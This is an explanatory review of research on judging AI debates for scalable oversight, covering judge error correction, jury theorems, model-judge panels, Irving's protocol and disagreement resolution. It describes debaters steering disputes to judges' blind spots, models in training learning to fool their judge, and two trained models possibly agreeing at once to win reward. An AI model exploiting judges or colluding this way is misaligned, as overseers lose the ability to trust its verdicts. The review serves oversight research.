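If nobody can score a judge on contested questions, one substitute is to score it on questions with known answers and assume that the error rate carries over. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones on a test with an answer key. On the contested questions, half the claims are true, but the judge finds the true ones less congenial and accepts only 70% of them. It therefore accepts 45% of all the claims. Someone who corrects this figure with the error rates from the test will calculate

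(0.45 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 36%

and conclude that about a third of the claims are true when half of them are. The correction has carried the judge's bias into the estimate and made it look like a measurement.

Ameur and colleagues show that such errors can be large even when politics isn't involved. They cite an analysis of three model judges that checked whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents, and a correction based on one overall error rate never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts.

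Their remedy is to have human experts check a random sample of the new cases. In a simulation with correlated judges, checking 10% kept the average error below one percentage point, while estimates from the judges' verdicts alone were off by up to 3.4 points. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly advises testing both the critic and the judge before using debate on a new kind of question. But these checks need someone who knows the answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that scoring a judge against fallible human labels measures agreement with the human, not correctness, so an auditor who thinks like Dana will rate Dana as reliable even where both are wrong.

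Some faults are more likely than others to transfer to contested questions. A judge that favours longer arguments about arithmetic will probably favour them about abortion too. Partisan bias, however, may appear only on political questions, as it did on Kahan and colleagues' gun control problem and not on their skin cream problem. Recently settled disputes, such as the checked claims about COVID-19, are a closer match to contested questions because judges still hold strong views about them. But the evidence was good enough to settle these disputes, so judges may find them easier than those that remain open.

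### Waiting for forecasts to resolve

Forecasts don't need an auditor, because the outcome shows which judge was right. If the 40 disputes that divide Dana and Eli were about future events, the first ten outcomes might all favour Dana, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. Following up the questions on which judges disagree is therefore the most efficient way to compare them.

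Resolved forecasts can also expose errors that all the judges share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with the outcomes of 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Before the outcomes were known, agreement among the three models might have seemed like strong confirmation. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the gap may not be exactly that large. The correlation was just as high when the researchers left out questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data.

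The main drawback is the time it takes for enough questions to resolve. It takes about 190 resolved questions to distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, and more if many of them depend on the same election or recession. Accuracy on questions that resolve within a year may also be a poor predictor of accuracy on questions that take thirty. Forecasts about policies are harder still to check, because people only see what happens under the policy they adopt.

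*group biases in long term policy design*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using forecasts to test advisers, since nobody can check their recommendations about the next century. Researchers could record which experts' forecasts tend to be too optimistic or lean towards one political side, then see whether their recommendations follow the same pattern. This is another form of transfer, from questions that can be checked to ones that can't. It might show that an adviser's pessimism about regulation has usually been wrong, which would be a reason to discount their view of the next regulation, but it could not show that they are wrong to value liberty over safety.

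### Hanson's policy debates

In July 2026, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using a language model as the judge of policy disputes. His blog post *LLM-judged policy debates* starts from the observation that conventional wisdom about a policy often conflicts with details that specialists know, and that experts who say so face accusations of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional view when someone asks for their opinion, but they also know many of the details. Hanson suggests that debaters could make a model confront the conflict:

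1. Two debaters and the model each write a short position on a policy claim, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
2. Each debater submits an analysis of up to roughly 2,000 words, citing expert sources and results.
3. The model responds with its own analysis and a new position.
4. The debaters and the model repeat the exchange twice more, and the model's last position is the verdict.

The participants might also agree in advance on a framework for the analysis, such as economic efficiency, and prepare the model to use it. This would turn part of a value question into a more factual one, because the model would only have to decide whether the policy is efficient, not whether efficiency matters more than fairness. But someone who rejects the framework would have no reason to accept the verdict as a guide to what the government should do.

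One commenter objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so the debates would become a contest of "magic phrases". Another disputed that people see models as less biased than experts, arguing that all sides already accuse models of bias. This commenter added that the training data and the manufacturer's safeguards can both introduce bias, and that nobody can refute the accusation because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict.

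The experiments above support the worry about manipulation, since every judge that Suttle and Lillis tested favoured some advocates over others. They also suggest that a judge might be too hard to move. The judge of moral dilemmas in Carro and colleagues' study usually chose the same side whoever was arguing, and a policy judge like that would keep repeating the conventional wisdom that Hanson wants to get past. Recording the model's position at the start would at least show whether it moved. But movement away from conventional wisdom could mean either that the model had absorbed neglected evidence or that one debater had chosen sources more cleverly.

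Trust in such a judge is a separate question from its accuracy. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026) describes scientists on opposing sides of a dispute who used an AI tool to state their claims precisely and to act as an impartial observer. According to the paper, this can strengthen perceptions of fairness. Researchers could first test the accuracy of Hanson's procedure on old policy disputes that later evidence settled, using a model trained before that evidence appeared. They could also vary the debaters in each dispute and swap the sides and speaking order to see how much the verdict depended on who was arguing.

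## Panels and procedures that reduce judge error

Swapping the order of the arguments and limiting their length each deal with a known bias. Other remedies are meant to work even when nobody knows which mistakes a judge will make. The oldest is to have several judges vote.

### What the jury theorem promises

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of many. It concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

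With three judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%. For seven judges, the same calculation adds the chances that exactly four, five, six or all seven are right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 7 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 71.0% |
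| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 29.0% |

In the second row, adding judges makes the verdict less accurate. This can easily happen when a debate is about something most people get wrong. In Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar technologies, people who began with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time after a debate. A majority of three such people, voting independently, would be right 42% of the time.

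It is harder to make judges independent than to make them competent. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions, but only 20% of the time on the other third, where most judges share a false belief that leads them to the wrong answer. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall.

| Questions | One judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | A very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
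| Ordinary (two-thirds) | 80% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Misleading (one-third) | 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0% |
| All | 60% | 63.2% | 65.6% | 66.7% |

Voting removes the judges' random errors but not their shared belief, so the panel's accuracy can never exceed 66.7%. A debater who can steer disputes towards the misleading questions is more likely to win before seven judges than before one.

Model judges seem to make the same mistakes as one another, so a panel of them may not correct those mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several language models with a cheaper type of judge, called Jev, at grading answers against written criteria. On 83 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of the reference labels may be mistaken, which would also make the judges appear to err together.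 But the panels were not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset.

A panel is better protected when only one judge fails. If six judges score an answer 8 out of 10 and a seventh malfunctions and gives it 0, the mean falls to 6.9 but the median stays at 8. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on panels of model judges, proves that a single corrupted judge can bias an average without limit, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. The paper tests this method by deliberately corrupting some of 13 judges. The guarantee does not cover a mistake that most of the panel makes.

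### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, a judge's systematic error on the last small claim can decide the whole outcome. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a diverse jury could make such errors harder to exploit, and they urgently call for solutions.

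Suppose each judge has a blind spot that covers 10% of the claims a debate might end on. A dishonest debater can beat a single judge by steering the dispute to any of those claims. To win a majority vote of three judges, it needs a claim that fools at least two of them. If all three have the same blind spot, 10% of claims still work, so the panel is no better than one judge. If the blind spots are independent, 2.8% of claims work against three judges and about 0.3% against seven. If the blind spots never overlap, no claim fools a majority.

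A capable debater might still find one of the 0.3%. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to measure how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, as well as on average. They also raise four open questions:

- Are judges' confidence ratings accurate enough to use as voting weights?
- How diverse should a jury be?
- Should its members discuss the case?
- Should people and AI systems serve together?

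*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes similar questions about people who rate AI outputs, as well as whether giving them more time to reflect would help or hurt. Carro and colleagues provide the first evidence on all four jury questions. Their debaters argued fixed statements and did not look for blind spots, so the results cover only average performance.

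### Voting and confidence among human judges

Carro and colleagues tested voting using answers from people who had each read a debate and judged it alone. They later sorted these people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's answers in two ways. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any human protocol in the study. Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028).

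Much of that improvement came from the debate itself, because the "before" figures are also group votes. The published percentages imply that individual judges' accuracy in the three source experiments rose from about 48% to 59%. For independent groups of three, the jury theorem predicts a rise from 48% to 63%. The final group vote matched that prediction almost exactly, at about 4 points above a typical individual. The low starting figure, which may be due to chance, accounts for some of the rest of the gain.

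Weighting votes by confidence did little in this test. Across the 72 groups, weighted voting got 47 right after the debate and plain voting got 45. In theory, weighting can do much more. The best weight for an independent judge who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% gets 0.4, so the first should outvote five of the second. But nobody knows a judge's true accuracy on a new kind of question, and stated confidence is an imperfect substitute.

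Keeping only confident verdicts can also reduce error. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of people who had read a debate were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident and 75.0% among those who were at least 85% confident. The 85% threshold keeps only 27.6% of verdicts, probably from about 60 people, so the 75.0% accuracy could easily be off by 10 points. The verdicts it discards were right about 56% of the time.

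Keeping only confident verdicts would be useful in training if a developer can produce enough debates to discard most of them. But it works only if confidence predicts accuracy, and it did not for the judges of Liu and colleagues' detective stories. The filter removes hesitant mistakes but keeps confident ones, so training on the remaining verdicts would reward a debater for making judges sure of a falsehood.

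### When judges talk to each other

Discussion among judges might help if one noticed something the others had missed, but it did not improve accuracy in an experiment by Carro and colleagues. People who had read the same debate joined a chat room in groups of two to four, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the session after 3 to 10 minutes. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%.

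Other people discussed the debate with two language models. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, but the change was not significant. Each model was instructed to argue for one of the two answers, so the discussion was closer to a second debate than to a jury of people and machines. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models that formed their own views would be useful jurors. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which even one minute of discussion in small groups improved their combined judgments, so the null result may be specific to this task or to these short text chats.

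The experiments with model judges show more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Most panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with a true or false general belief written into its prompt. In half the panels the judges with the true belief had a majority of one, and in the other half those with the false belief did. The table gives final accuracy.

| Method | 3 judges | 7 judges |
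|---|---|---|
| Voting | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Voting weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, no consensus required | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, consensus required | 44.0% | not run |
| Discussion among different models, no consensus required | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was significant, but the design gave panel size little chance to matter. If every judge followed its prompt, a vote would be right whenever the true belief had the majority and wrong otherwise, so it would score 50% with any number of judges. The experiment therefore illustrates how shared error affects a panel, but it is a weak test of whether larger panels help when their members think independently. The 62.1% for weighted voting doesn't show a benefit from debate, since those panels had scored 63.1% before reading one.

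During discussion, judges tended to join the majority. On the three-judge Claude panels, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy significantly, mostly because panels with a well-informed majority were talked out of correct answers. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

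Outnumbered judges also abandoned a true belief more often (25.8%) than they abandoned a false one (17.7%). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for how confident each side was (p = .22). They also acknowledge that judges may simply have held the false beliefs more firmly.

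*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion among model judges can amplify bias, including position bias, verbosity bias and the tendency to follow the crowd. Counting the votes judges cast before any discussion avoids this, since the discussion can't affect those votes.

### Whether diversity is what helped

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five models and different personas from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude judges fell slightly. With three judges, the difference between mixed panels and panels of identical judges was smaller and not significant. On the mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer only 11.1% of the time.

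Carro and colleagues note that they changed the models and the personas together, so they cannot tell which mattered. The mixed panels could also have improved because they contained better judges for this task, even if variety by itself does nothing. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had dropped false beliefs more readily than Claude when judging debates alone. Comparing the mixed panel with seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of better judges. The researchers also did not try voting with mixed panels, although voting was the better method on uniform ones.

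### Planning for a limited number of human errors

A vote can't correct an error that most judges share, so another approach is to change the debate to tolerate such errors. UK AISI lists systematic human error as a major open problem in the theory of debate. Irving, who led the original debate proposal, sketches a partial solution in *Dodging systematic human errors* (May 2025).

He treats the human judge as an oracle, a box that takes a question and returns an answer:

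H: X → ΔY

A human H is modelled as a function from X, the set of possible questions, to ΔY, the set of probability distributions over answers. The output is a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. A procedure M breaks a large question into many small ones and puts them to H. Running all of M would require far too many human answers, so the debaters pick out a few questions that matter. The argument for safety then depends entirely on the claim that M(H), the answer M would give if someone ran it in full, is safe.

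For that claim to hold, M must work around human errors. It can average out random errors by asking the same question repeatedly, but if people always get a question wrong, M has to reach the conclusion through different questions. Irving therefore starts with a simpler procedure that is safe only if human errors are absent or random. He then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which limits how many systematic errors there are without specifying where they occur.

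In the debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Irving also lets Bob choose a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, covering at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a bridge is safe, and her case depends on people's tendency to misjudge welds. If less than an ε-fraction of the questions are about welds, Bob can mark them all and supply the right answers. He could also abuse this power when the bridge is safe, by declaring its welds defective. Alice then needs a second argument, perhaps from load tests, that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of welds. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument survives an ε-fraction of errors. This protection also causes some true claims to lose, because every argument for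 them depends on judgments Bob can overturn.

Bob's rule might have to cover too many questions to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question as it arises. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so it can't adjust its answers to suit the debate, and the judge can test it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The idea comes from cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020 after finding that debaters could win with ambiguous language. It needs a debater whose state can be saved and restored, so experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce it, as UK AISI notes. Cliff would also have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

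### Where the errors are and how to count them

Whether a small ε is enough depends on the choice of μ. If μ is the range of questions people normally answer, an ε of 1% means they get 99% of those right, but this may not make them reliable judges. Trained debaters may produce strange questions that almost nobody would otherwise ask, nearly all of which fall within the 1% that people get wrong. People would then be wrong throughout the debate. Alternatively, μ could be the set of questions that trained debaters actually ask. A developer can observe these, but still has to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

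The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that no experiment could establish ε, because many of the relevant questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied with two options. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can give more accurate answers, and if μ is known, comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this isn't a great option. It gives only as much protection as still allows useful work, which may be less than human error requires.

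Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems to fail. An oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops replaces the human, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program does. If μ covers all programs equally, the answers relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overturn all of them without exceeding his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. A μ concentrated on the questions likely to arise in this debate would restrict Bob more but would also make a low error rate harder to justify.

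*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies debates that repeatedly break a problem into parts, and shows that fractional block sensitivity determines which problems they can solve efficiently. This quantity measures how much a conclusion depends on individual answers, roughly by counting the separate groups of answers that could each change the outcome. Like Irving's model, the result treats human judgment as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. According to the paper, protocols can become much stronger when the box is open, as in classical results about interactive proofs. Knowing where human judges make errors might strengthen debate in a similar way, but that knowledge would have to come from experiments on judges. Irving's protocol remains a theoretical proposal that he did not test on people or trained models.

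### Checklists and written criteria

A checklist is the easiest remedy to implement. With one, a judge could name the claim that would settle the dispute, see whether either side has offered something to check, check it, and only then choose a winner. These steps are meant to keep judges from weighing evidence unevenly or being swayed by presentation. They help little if the judge lacks the knowledge to carry out the check.

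Kenton and colleagues gave their mathematics judge written criteria of this kind. For training without a critic, they told the judge to be objective, ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the original final answer was correct. The judge was also to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, since the solver might cite theorems that do not exist. These criteria weren't enough, because the model in training still learned to fool the judge. The experiment doesn't show whether hacking would have been worse without them, since every judge in the comparison had criteria.

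Criteria worked better when they changed what the judge had to do. For example, Yang and colleagues' judges compared answers one criterion at a time, and Zhou's judge had to write down its own answer first. Long lists of criteria risk the leniency and sensitivity to item order that Liao and colleagues and Dussert found.

The main evidence on whether checklists help human judges of AI debates is indirect. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, citing physical evidence was inconsistently linked to judging correctly. A direct test would randomly give a checklist to half the judges of each debate. The debaters would also need to have seen the checklist, because a trained debater will learn to supply whatever is on it.

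### Asking the debaters to settle their disagreement

The judge's task would be easier if the debaters narrowed the dispute first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with something closer to mediation. Two models that have independently reached different answers read each other's arguments and look for the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's and writes a new argument. They continue until they agree or have had five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

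The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific and academic, on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over both pairs of models, accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The table shows each pair separately.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
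|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate cases, with no replies | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always believing the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Debate is an easy baseline to beat here, since a judge who chose at random between the two models' answers would score 50%. Disagreement resolution beat every alternative with the second pair of models. With the first pair, the judge did better by reading two separate cases than by using disagreement resolution, and would have done better still by always believing Claude.

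The judges also had very little to check. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Only 12 disputes were left for it to decide. Its accuracy was therefore approximately

P(both models end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining dispute. If 2% of disputes remain, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds a single percentage point. The experiment shows that two models can often correct each other. It barely tests the more interesting claim, that a weak judge can settle a dispute once someone has reduced it to a crux.

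This also explains why the method helped the weakest judges most, since a judge that follows whatever the models agree on gains nothing from its own ability. Using GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with the method than with debate, while the stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate.

When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge gets almost no warning, and the models' stated confidence helps little. The models were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Their Brier scores were about 0.1 when they were right and 0.5 when they were wrong, close to those of a model that always reports 75% confidence.

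Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, and they did not use the method in training. A judge that accepts nearly every answer the models agree on would reward agreement on a wrong answer as readily as agreement on a right one. Two models trained on its verdicts could therefore earn the reward by agreeing immediately, whereas in a debate one of them would lose by doing so.
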